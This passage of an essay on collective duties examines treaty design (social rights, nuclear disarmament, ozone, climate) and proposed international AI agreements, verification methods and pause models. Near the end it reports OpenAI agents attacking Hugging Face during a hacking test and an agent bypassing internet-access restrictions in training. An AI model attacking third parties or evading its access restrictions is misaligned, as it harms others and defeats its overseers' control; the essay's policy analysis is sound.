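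In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, Stephanie Collins places the duty on individuals. She doubts that an individual can have a duty to do what only a group could do, since duties require ability. But she thinks individuals can have "collectivisation duties" to take steps toward forming a group that can act. Once the group exists, it has the duty to act. This fits the vineyard case, where the crowd of strangers has no way of making a decision. No one in the crowd has a duty to pick all the grapes, but someone can suggest a meeting.

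Sometimes people don't have time to form an organisation. Collins thinks they should then respond to each other with the aim of producing the outcome or forming a group, according to the review of her book *Group Duties* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If several strangers see someone drowning, the strong swimmers might go in while a poor swimmer calls the emergency services.

A duty to organise is a dynamic duty, because organising makes a goal achievable that no one could achieve alone. It has the same limits as other dynamic duties, so if nine of the companies have already refused to meet, the tenth doesn't have to bankrupt itself arranging further meetings. But calling a meeting usually costs far less than halving the catch, and a failed meeting does little harm. A company can therefore have a duty to organise even when the chance of agreement is too low to justify cutting its catch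 alone.

The fishery shows how these duties vary with an agent's powers.

| | Doing one's part | Conditional duty | Duty to organise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Citizen** | Buy fish only from boats that limit their catch | Accept higher prices if other customers do | Tell others she is willing, and join or start a campaign |
| **Company** | Halve its own catch | Sign a contract that takes effect once all ten have signed | Propose the contract and open its records to inspectors |
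| **State** | Limit the catch of its own fleet | Ratify a treaty that takes effect when its neighbours ratify | Call negotiations and help pay for shared monitoring |

A citizen can do little alone about the size of the catch, but her state can do more, and some of her duties come from belonging to it. In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins argues that citizens of wealthy and powerful states have "membership duties" to help their state fulfil its own duties. She also thinks individuals have duties to signal that they are willing to coordinate. Signalling takes little effort, and others may need to see it before they dare to act.

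A state usually has the most demanding duty to organise. If all ten companies are in one country, the government can impose the limit by law, and no company has to trust the others. A government that says the companies should act first is leaving the job to agents much less able to do it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A change in one AI company's policy raises the same questions. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy describing how it will manage the risks of increasingly capable systems. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over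 a competitor.

In the policy, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others kept training and releasing systems without strong protections. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In effect, Anthropic says it is in the first surgeon's position, where doing its part alone would make things worse.

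Critics can reply that a pledge to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing. If a company will pause only when it is well ahead, its promise lapses in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The rule also works badly if every developer adopts it. At most one can have a significant lead over all the others, so at most one would pause. In a close race none would, and each could truthfully blame its rivals.

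The professor's numbers help show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a pause by all the leading developers is worth 10, no pause is worth 5, and a pause by Anthropic alone is worth 0. Anthropic should then pause only if the chance that the others will join it is above 50%. If a lone pause is instead worth 4, because it slows progress a little and convinces some governments that the danger is real, the required chance falls to about 17%. If a lone pause is worth 6, Anthropic should pause whatever the others do. No one has measured these values, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that a lone pause would be useless. Its argument could still be right, but there is reason to have the estimate checked by someone without a financial stake in it.

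Even if Anthropic is right about a lone pause, it doesn't follow that it may simply carry on. Its argument shows at most that it has no unconditional duty to do its part. If pausing without adequate safeguards would be worth having as a general rule, Anthropic may still have a duty to help create the mutual assurance that would make a joint pause possible. The policy does include recommendations for the whole industry, but a recommendation doesn't tell any company what its rivals will do. Anthropic could go further:

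- It could publish the exact terms on which it would pause together with named competitors.
- It could let independent inspectors check its compliance, so that rivals wouldn't have to take its word for it.
- It could press governments for a rule that binds every developer, especially if competition law restricts what companies can agree among themselves.

Each of these steps would set the company back much less than pausing alone, and the company could still compete if its rivals refused. Governments can do more because they can make the rules binding, and treaty verification can assure each state that the others are complying.

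The earlier pledge strengthens the case for a duty of this kind. A company that never promised to pause could say that organising its rivals isn't its job. Anthropic did promise, and it withdrew the promise largely because of what its rivals might do. If it doesn't try to reach an agreement with them, it is partly responsible for the lack of one. It will have a much better excuse for continuing if it seriously tries and they refuse.

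## International law that requires steps toward unmet goals

Governments have signed treaties that commit them to goals they can't yet achieve, such as decent housing for everyone or a world without nuclear weapons. Treaty negotiators have to decide many details that the moral grounds for such duties leave open, including when the first step is due, how much effort is enough, and whether anyone outside the government can check. Their choices have had very different results.

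### Conduct and result

Lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct from obligations of result. A doctor usually has an *obligation of conduct* to treat a patient with proper care, and if she does so and the patient still dies, she hasn't broken it. A courier who guarantees delivery by Friday has an *obligation of result*, and he has broken it if the parcel arrives on Monday, however hard he tried.

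The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, applied this distinction to states in its 2025 opinion on climate change. A state breaks an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, but not if it uses them all and still does not reach the goal. Under the United Nations' 1992 climate convention, each country has an obligation of result to publish an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and an obligation of conduct to cooperate in developing cleaner technology.

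This gives treaty drafters a way to respect the principle that ought implies can. A treaty can demand results for steps that are feasible now, such as counting emissions, and effort toward a goal that no government can guarantee, such as a stable climate. The Court warned that the line between these two kinds of duty isn't strict and that neither is automatically more onerous. A duty to use every available means could be far more demanding than a duty to publish a report.

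### Economic and social rights

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, includes rights to food, housing, health and education, among others. Many of the countries that joined couldn't have provided all of these immediately. Article 2(1) therefore requires each state "to take steps", using the maximum of its available resources, to achieve the rights progressively. Lawyers call this *progressive realisation*.

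A government could easily abuse this flexibility by always promising to begin next year. The Covenant's monitoring body, a committee of independent experts, tried to prevent that in the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 3* (1990), which interprets the article as follows:

- **Immediate steps.** The full realisation of the rights can take time, but a state must start within a reasonably short time of joining. Its steps must be "deliberate, concrete and targeted".
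- **A minimum core.** If a significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or basic education, the Committee presumes that the state is failing in its duties.
- **Backward moves.** A state that deliberately reduces people's enjoyment of the rights has to justify this fully, in light of all the Covenant's rights and all the resources it could have used.
- **Duties that survive scarcity.** Even a state that clearly lacks resources must monitor how far people are going without, plan improvements, and protect the most vulnerable through cheap, targeted programmes.

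The Committee accepts a lack of resources as an excuse for not providing the minimum core, provided the state can demonstrate that it made every effort to use what it had and gave these needs priority. The minimum core is therefore consistent with "ought implies can", even though some states may be too poor to provide it. The burden of proving inability falls on the state. The Committee also counts resources available through international assistance, so a government that turned down aid would find it harder to show that it lacked resources.

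Since 2013, people in countries that accept the procedure have been able to complain to the Committee directly. One complaint came from Mohamed Ben Djazia and Naouel Bellili, who rented a room in Madrid with their two young children. Their landlord didn't renew the lease, and they lost the room in October 2013 after a court ordered their eviction. Ben Djazia had repeatedly applied for public housing since 1999. Spain argued that it had done what it could with limited resources.

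In *Ben Djazia and Bellili v. Spain* (2017), the Committee found that Spain had violated the family's right to housing. The Madrid region had sold almost 3,000 public homes to private investors when many people needed them, and Spain hadn't adequately explained why the sale was necessary.

The Committee could point to a decision that left the authorities with fewer homes to offer, and ask Spain to justify it, without working out how many homes Spain could have afforded. The reasoning resembles the case of the borrower who gambles away her repayment and then says she can't pay. This method works best when a government has visibly made things worse. It is harder to use against a government that never built the homes, because the Committee then has to judge how much the government could have raised in taxes and what else it needed the money for. The Committee also cannot force a state to follow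 its findings.

### The duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In Article VI, all parties undertake "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no date for disarmament or timetable for reductions.

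In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the International Court of Justice (1996) interpreted Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an obligation to achieve "a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith. The article's wording alone seems to impose only an obligation of conduct, which a state could fulfil by negotiating sincerely even if the talks failed. But all fourteen judges agreed that states must "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to disarmament.

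Christopher Ford, an American arms control official, objected in 2007 that states had promised only to pursue negotiations. The text supports his reading, but the Court's interpretation has a sensible purpose, since a duty to negotiate would mean little if a state could fulfil it by attending meetings forever. But no state can conclude a treaty alone, so if negotiations fail or never start, someone has to work out which states are responsible, and each can blame the others.

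*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how nuclear-weapon states disagreed at the conference about their responsibilities under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States said that all five nuclear-weapon states have responsibilities under the article, and that it had proposed multilateral talks. China said it had no interest in talks that would shift America's "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. Russia and China also regretted that the United States hadn't taken up opportunities to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. All three governments could present themselves as willing to disarm under the right conditions, but no disarmament talks followed.

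A court could in principle decide whether these excuses are good enough. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to bring all nine nuclear-armed states before the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states hadn't accepted the Court's jurisdiction. India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, so the Marshall Islands argued that they had the same duty under customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

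In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without considering whether anyone had broken the duty. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, because the country hadn't made clear enough to each government beforehand that it was accusing that government of a breach. The judges split 8–8 in the British case, which the president decided with his casting vote, and 9–7 in the other two. The Court had earlier said unanimously that the duty exists, but these rulings left open what counts as breaking it.

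### After the 2026 review conference

That leaves the review conferences, held roughly every five years, which have sometimes made Article VI more specific. In 2000, the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps toward disarmament, as MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* recounts. The steps included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals, according to a paper on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But a final document requires unanimity, and the parties last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

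The 2026 NPT review conference, the third in a row to fail, ended on 22 May after four weeks. The immediate obstacle was that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran rejected it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that regional issues also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail, and argues that review conferences shouldn't focus on them.

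However, removing the sentence about Iran would have done little for disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons had asked for commitments with dates, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators removed or weakened passages including those on the urgency of disarmament, the criticism of growing arsenals, and the call for a successor to New START. The final draft asked only for a "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control discussions.

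The failure also prevented a modest improvement in accountability. Under the draft, the parties would have held structured discussions of the nuclear-weapon states' national reports at the next conference, in 2031. The United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on reviews separately, but China said that selecting part of the package wasn't feasible, and Russia also objected. Six months after the meeting, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

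The general legal duty to negotiate remains, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed when the conference closed. But New START, which set the last agreed limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

There has been some progress since 1970. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, according to a count quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But most of this reduction followed the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow that set numerical limits, dates and inspections. Article VI may have given supporters of those agreements an extra argument, but it didn't stop the arms race, which continued for more than fifteen years after 1970.

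### The ozone treaties

In the 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Governments couldn't agree on cuts, so they began with a treaty that required none. Under the Vienna Convention of March 1985, they promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures" according to their means. The Convention also set out a procedure for adding protocols, which are further treaties with more specific duties.

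They used it two and a half years later. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set dated limits for industrialised countries, which had to:

- freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989;
- cut it by 20% from mid-1993;
- cut it by 50% from mid-1998.

Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years.

In London in 1990, the parties went further and agreed to end CFC consumption in industrialised countries by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996. A UN scientific assessment in 2022 found that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned ozone-depleting substances. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

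Several parts of the Protocol made these later steps easier. Parties had to report their production and trade every year, and to review the limits at least every four years in light of new science. If they couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing enough of the world's consumption could tighten the limits on substances already covered. The change then bound every party without new ratification. Unlike at the nuclear conference, where Iran or the United States could block a final document, no single government could block these changes.

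The Protocol also dealt with the fear of acting alone. It took effect only after at least eleven states representing two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The duty was conditional, like the one in the fishing companies' contract, but it didn't require full participation, so one reluctant country couldn't stop it. Parties then restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change.

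The deadlines probably also made the goal more feasible. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had mostly abandoned its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely. It expanded the search once regulation looked likely again, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Once companies could see that the market for CFCs would shrink, they had a reason to develop alternatives, and those alternatives made stricter limits cheaper to meet.

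### The same design applied to the climate

The climate treaties copied this design. The 1992 convention set general obligations, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added emission targets for developed countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, all countries submit their own targets, and each new target is supposed to go further than the last. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice described the later treaties as giving "greater specification" to the convention's general obligations.

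The results have been much weaker so far. The United States never ratified Kyoto, Canada withdrew from it, and the policies in place in 2022 would have led to warming well above the Paris limits.

The Court did clarify how much effort an obligation of conduct requires. A state must use every available means, a standard known in environmental law as *due diligence*. Suppose two countries have the same resources. One adopts every measure it can, but a drought shuts down its hydroelectric dams and its emissions fall by only 5%. The other does nothing, but a recession closes its factories and its emissions fall by 10%. Only the first has acted with due diligence, even though the second made the larger cut.

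The Court also said that where a treaty obliges a state to adopt policies on emissions, those policies must be able to achieve the required goal, and adopting one "as a mere formality" isn't enough. Otherwise, a government could fulfil a duty to take steps by taking steps that make no progress toward the goal.

IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* reports that the Court treated the 1.5°C target as legally binding and called for ambitious measures, especially from the largest emitters. But under a duty of due diligence, proving that a particular state had broken the law would require showing what else it could have done, not only that the target was missed. The opinion itself isn't binding, although CAUL's *The ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States*, a textbook chapter, describes it as an authoritative statement of the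 law, partly because the judges were unanimous.

### Which features seem to matter

| | Social rights covenant | Article VI | Ozone treaties | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadlines** | Prompt first steps, no date for the goal | None for disarmament | Dated cuts for all parties | Countries choose their own targets |
| **Reporting** | Regular reports to experts | Weak reporting on disarmament | Annual figures | Regular reports on emissions |
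| **Review** | Experts assess each state | Conferences that need unanimity | Scientific reviews, with majority votes to tighten limits | Collective reviews every five years |
| **Backward moves** | Allowed only with full justification | No specific rule | Binding limits on consumption | New targets should go further than old ones |
| **Movement** | Varies by country, cause hard to isolate | Large cuts, mostly through separate agreements, then a stall | Near-complete phase-out | Too slow to meet the goal |

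Article VI has made it easiest for states to cite a duty without acting on it. They can affirm the goal at every conference, blame each other for the lack of talks, and veto anything more specific. The Covenant makes this harder, because each state has to answer for its own conduct and the Committee can ask about a particular decision, such as the sale in Madrid. The ozone treaties made it hardest, because anyone could compare a country's reported consumption with its limit for that year.

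The climate treaties suggest that deadlines, reporting, review and a rule against backward moves are not enough on their own to produce results. Countries under the Paris Agreement report regularly, review their progress and promise to raise their targets, but they are still moving too slowly. Reporting can show that a country isn't making progress, but it doesn't give the country a reason to act.

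Deadlines may be a result of feasibility as well as a cause of it. Governments are more willing to accept a strict timetable if they already expect to meet it. Only a few companies made CFCs, substitutes turned out to be affordable, and rich countries expected large health benefits from protecting the ozone layer. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace, and nuclear-armed states believe their weapons protect them from attack. A climate or disarmament treaty with the Montreal Protocol's deadlines and voting rules might have failed, or never attracted enough signatures.

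Comparing periods within one area removes some of these differences. Much the same governments negotiated over the same gases in the 1985 Vienna Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, but only the Protocol required cuts. Washington and Moscow were bound by Article VI throughout, but made their largest agreed reductions under treaties with numbers and dates. These comparisons are still confounded by other changes. British scientists announced the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, and the Cold War was ending when the two powers agreed to their deepest nuclear cuts.

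Article VI is enough to show that a binding duty to pursue a goal doesn't guarantee progress. Three cases, or four with the climate treaties, are far too few to show that any particular feature causes progress, or how much difference it makes. Still, for drafters of other agreements, including AI treaties, dated duties to take steps that are already feasible have a clear advantage over a general duty to negotiate, because it is much easier to tell when a government has broken them.

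## Proposed AI treaties and the obstacles they face

MIRI's November 2025 draft agreement includes the numbers, deadlines and inspections that Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lacks. Scher and colleagues say many of the figures are guesses that negotiators would have to revise. Even so, a government that had signed the agreement couldn't claim to be complying just because it was still negotiating.

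### What the draft would prohibit

The draft would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require supervision of those above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also cap further training of existing models at 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Developers have already released the weights of many large models, so governments can't stop people from using those models, but they may be able to stop people from greatly improving them.

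Governments would also have to stop research that makes AI more capable or harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a system to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a system that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train in 2027 would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> in 2031, barely enough to require monitoring.

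Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move it into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The rule therefore spares hobbyists but makes a large secret training run very slow. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, and the draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

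The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even by the paper's account. According to an appendix, governments would find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 1,000 within ten days, but would need up to two years to find the smallest. A government could therefore miss the deadline and break the rule despite doing everything it could. It would make more sense to impose an obligation of result for large clusters and an obligation of conduct for small ones.

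The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, which would have to make its decisions unanimously. A technical body under the Council would run the inspections, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve each supervised training run in writing.

Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a country with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The Council would review whether this was justified. A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. It could still face an attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

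One weakness is that a surprise inspection needs the Council's consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own sites. The other country could still act on evidence from satellites, spies and whistleblowers. But no neutral body would have checked that evidence before one nuclear power considered attacking another's data centres.

### Six stages toward the agreement

Because governments don't have the will to adopt all this now, Scher and colleagues describe a staged path. They present it as one possible scenario, not a recommendation.

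1. **Building confidence.** The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification, and interested governments begin talks.
2. **Communicating.** Senior officials set up secure channels. Each side confidentially tells the other once a year what its most consequential systems do and where its data centres are, and gives notice of major training runs. Other countries begin to disclose information voluntarily.
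3. **Negotiating limits.** The two countries lead talks on the training ban, the consolidation of chips and the research restrictions, and test ways of checking what chips are doing.
4. **Adopting the agreement.** The full set of rules takes effect.
5. **Using the time.** Researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrations of power.
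6. **Building superintelligence safely.** The world applies what it has learned and keeps the safety mechanisms in place.

The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened. A secure channel could prevent a misunderstanding about a cyberattack, and governments could use chip tracking to enforce export controls.

The third stage is a much bigger jump, because governments would have to give up something they value. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, but a leader could understand the argument and still think the risk is small. The path also has no dates for moving from one stage to the next. Like the parties to Article VI, governments could stay at the talking stage for decades while saying they support the goal.

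### A pause button and a way out

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button", a system of controls that could temporarily halt large training runs. Some controls would be built into the hardware, such as a cap on the operations a cluster can perform. Others would track chips from the factory to the user, or restrict who may make and export them.

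This proposal is more a set of tools than a treaty. Most of the tools come from earlier MIRI research, so the proposal isn't independent evidence that they would work. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they don't assume political will, institutions or mature technology. They also make the useful suggestion that regulators could keep the limit up to date by lowering it whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute.

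A government deciding whether to sign will also want to know how the limits end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified what had to be achieved before the whole treaty ended. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

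The MIRI draft, by contrast, has no end date, and either the United States or China could block any loosening of its terms. A complete deadlock would therefore keep the MIRI agreement in force but apparently end Finke's. This difference matters to anyone worried about lock-in, the tendency of an arrangement, once adopted, to block moves to a better one.

The two proposals also differ on how much notice a country must give to leave early. Finke would allow a country to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A member could then respond in time if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, which gives the remaining members more time to make sure that the departing country isn't a threat.

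An agreement that is easier to leave is probably more accessible, since governments risk less by signing it, but it is also less stable. Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date has a similar drawback, because companies that expect the limits to lapse can spend the last year preparing to race.

### Technical obstacles

No government will accept strict limits if it can't tell whether its rivals are obeying them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives rough estimates of how feasible various checks are and how long they would take to build. The estimates assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so they don't show which checks today's governments are likely to accept.

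| Method | What it would do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Confirm that declared chips stay where they are | Usable now, if governments allow access |
| Register of chips | Record who owns each chip and where it is | Under a year, with a "high" feasibility rating |
| Secure device fitted beside existing chips | Report a chip's location, and perhaps its use | One to two years to develop, then about a year to make and fit |
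| New chips with stronger security | Report location without a visit | At least two years, then more than a year to replace most of the old chips |

Most of the methods in the study aren't ready. A year later, Scher and colleagues still cited an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state, and they knew of no significant progress.

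Locating chips is also easier than checking what they are being used for. Inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared work, but only in a data centre that both sides trusted. They could instead limit how much data flows between groups of chips, so each group could run a model but the groups couldn't train one together. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

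The two MIRI papers differ on how easy it is to find a secret data centre. The 2024 study suggests that searching for buildings may reveal those with more than 50,000 chips, and favours tracking chips from the factory. The 2025 draft says that intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000. Undeclared chips are a bigger problem if the 2024 study is right. The 2025 draft estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

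These obstacles are mostly soft constraints, because money and research could weaken them. But some are hard constraints on what can be done by a given date. No one can fit secure devices to the world's chips by next spring, however much they spend, or recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Institutional obstacles

No international body has the authority or staff to carry out these inspections. Governments have built such bodies before, for nuclear and chemical weapons, so this constraint is soft. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is hard to include in a treaty because of its disputed status, but this constraint is also soft. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors already work in Taiwan under a special arrangement with the United States, which an AI agreement could copy.

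Enforcement against a superpower is much harder to arrange. Finke assumes that signatories won't be able to shut down each other's chips, so their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. The MIRI draft mentions mutual "kill switches" as an option but doesn't include them. They would make cheating harder, but each government would have to give a rival the power to disable some of its most valuable equipment. This constraint is also soft, but only because governments could in principle agree to something they now have strong reasons to refuse.

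### Unwilling governments and willing executives

The most important obstacle at present is motivational. Donald Trump said in late September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and soon afterwards vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* and the Associated Press. This obstacle is soft, because he or a later president could change that policy.

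Some company leaders now want to go further than the president. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

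The promises covered only the evaluators. That step places little burden on a company and doesn't require it to slow down, so it is weak evidence that the company would accept a pause.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for tools to slow development, which is a request for what Gilabert calls dynamic power. Someone who hasn't decided whether a slowdown would be good can still want governments to be able to impose one, if they trust governments not to misuse that ability.

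OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can pause some of its own training. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training its latest models for release and kept its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then said it would pause other training of its most capable models, and their use of tools.

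So a developer can't truthfully say that it is unable to pause. But OpenAI paused in response to its own failures, on its own terms, and without promising to stay paused for years while its rivals caught up. Its pauses therefore don't show that a long, verified halt is feasible for the industry, or that OpenAI would choose to join one.

Washington and Beijing have taken steps that resemble the first two stages of the MIRI path. In September they agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November their leaders agreed on human control of military AI, according to VOA. Neither agreement limits AI training. Their value for a later treaty depends on whether officials use the dialogue for work such as testing verification methods.

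### How a pause can wear out

Supporters of a treaty could wait for better politics if all these obstacles were soft and stayed soft. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to think that even a pause both sides have accepted may get harder to keep. The paper tests "Plan A", a proposal from the research group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

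The model has a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

Suppose both countries pause but continue to build data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that this doubles each country's research capacity every year. If the follower starts cheating on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits until month 12, it needs only 8.61 months, and if it waits until month 24, it needs 5.74. The visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed, but the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

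Gan then asks when monitoring would be good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both countries to accept. Before monitoring costs, the example gives each country 2.5 units of value if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other country doesn't respond in time. A cheater that is caught in time ends up in the race. If *P* is the probability of being caught in time, honesty is at least as good as cheating when:

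*2.5 ≥ 1P + 3.2(1 − P), so P ≥ 32%.*

Suppose monitoring would uncover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond. The chance of catching the cheater in time is 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>, which reaches 32% when *m* is about 0.383/*w*. So if the response time halves, the detection rate *m* has to double to keep the same chance.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and each gains only 1.5 from pausing instead of racing. Neither will therefore accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Putting the two limits together:

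*w ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.*

The follower's catch-up time falls below this critical value at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

No one should treat month 18.9 as a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the result changes a lot with the inputs:

- If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last through month 31.8, near the end of the 36-month pause in the example. If it costs twice as much, the pause can't start.
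- If a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering the cheating, the date moves forward to month 10.9.
- If both countries do the same safety research and can verify it, the date moves back to month 25.5.
- If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause can't start at the baseline cost.

The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive defeat. In the simulation, if the leader kept to a 36-month pause while the follower cheated from the start, the follower would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart and still reach the final level first. If a temporary lead isn't decisive, how soon the follower overtakes the leader matters less.

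Whatever the exact numbers, if compute grows during a pause, the pause needs cheaper monitoring, faster responses or stricter terms as it goes on. One stricter term would be a limit on making new chips. The MIRI draft tracks new chips but lets monitored factories keep making them.

When governments begin the research also matters. Suppose a secure device would halve the cost of monitoring but takes two to three years to develop and install. If governments start work when the pause begins, then on the baseline figures the pause will fail before the device is ready. If they start two years earlier, the device could be ready in time.

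The chance to reach an agreement can also disappear. Scher and colleagues argue that delay lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities. Once someone has trained a system that is dangerous to run, inspectors will have to control how people use it as well as what they train. As with the vineyard, by the time governments are willing to act, they might no longer be able to. But a government makes things worse if it rushes into a bad treaty because the chance is about to disappear.

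### The case against limits

The most obvious drawback of a halt is that people would lose the benefits of better AI. The draft would let them keep using today's systems, but they would miss the discoveries that later systems would have made. Suppose that unrestricted development would prevent a million deaths a year through better medicine. A ten-year halt would then cause 10 million more deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, it would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. People who expect superintelligence to be very dangerous will readily accept this tradeoff, but those who think the danger is remote, or that a halt would only delay it, may reasonably reject it.

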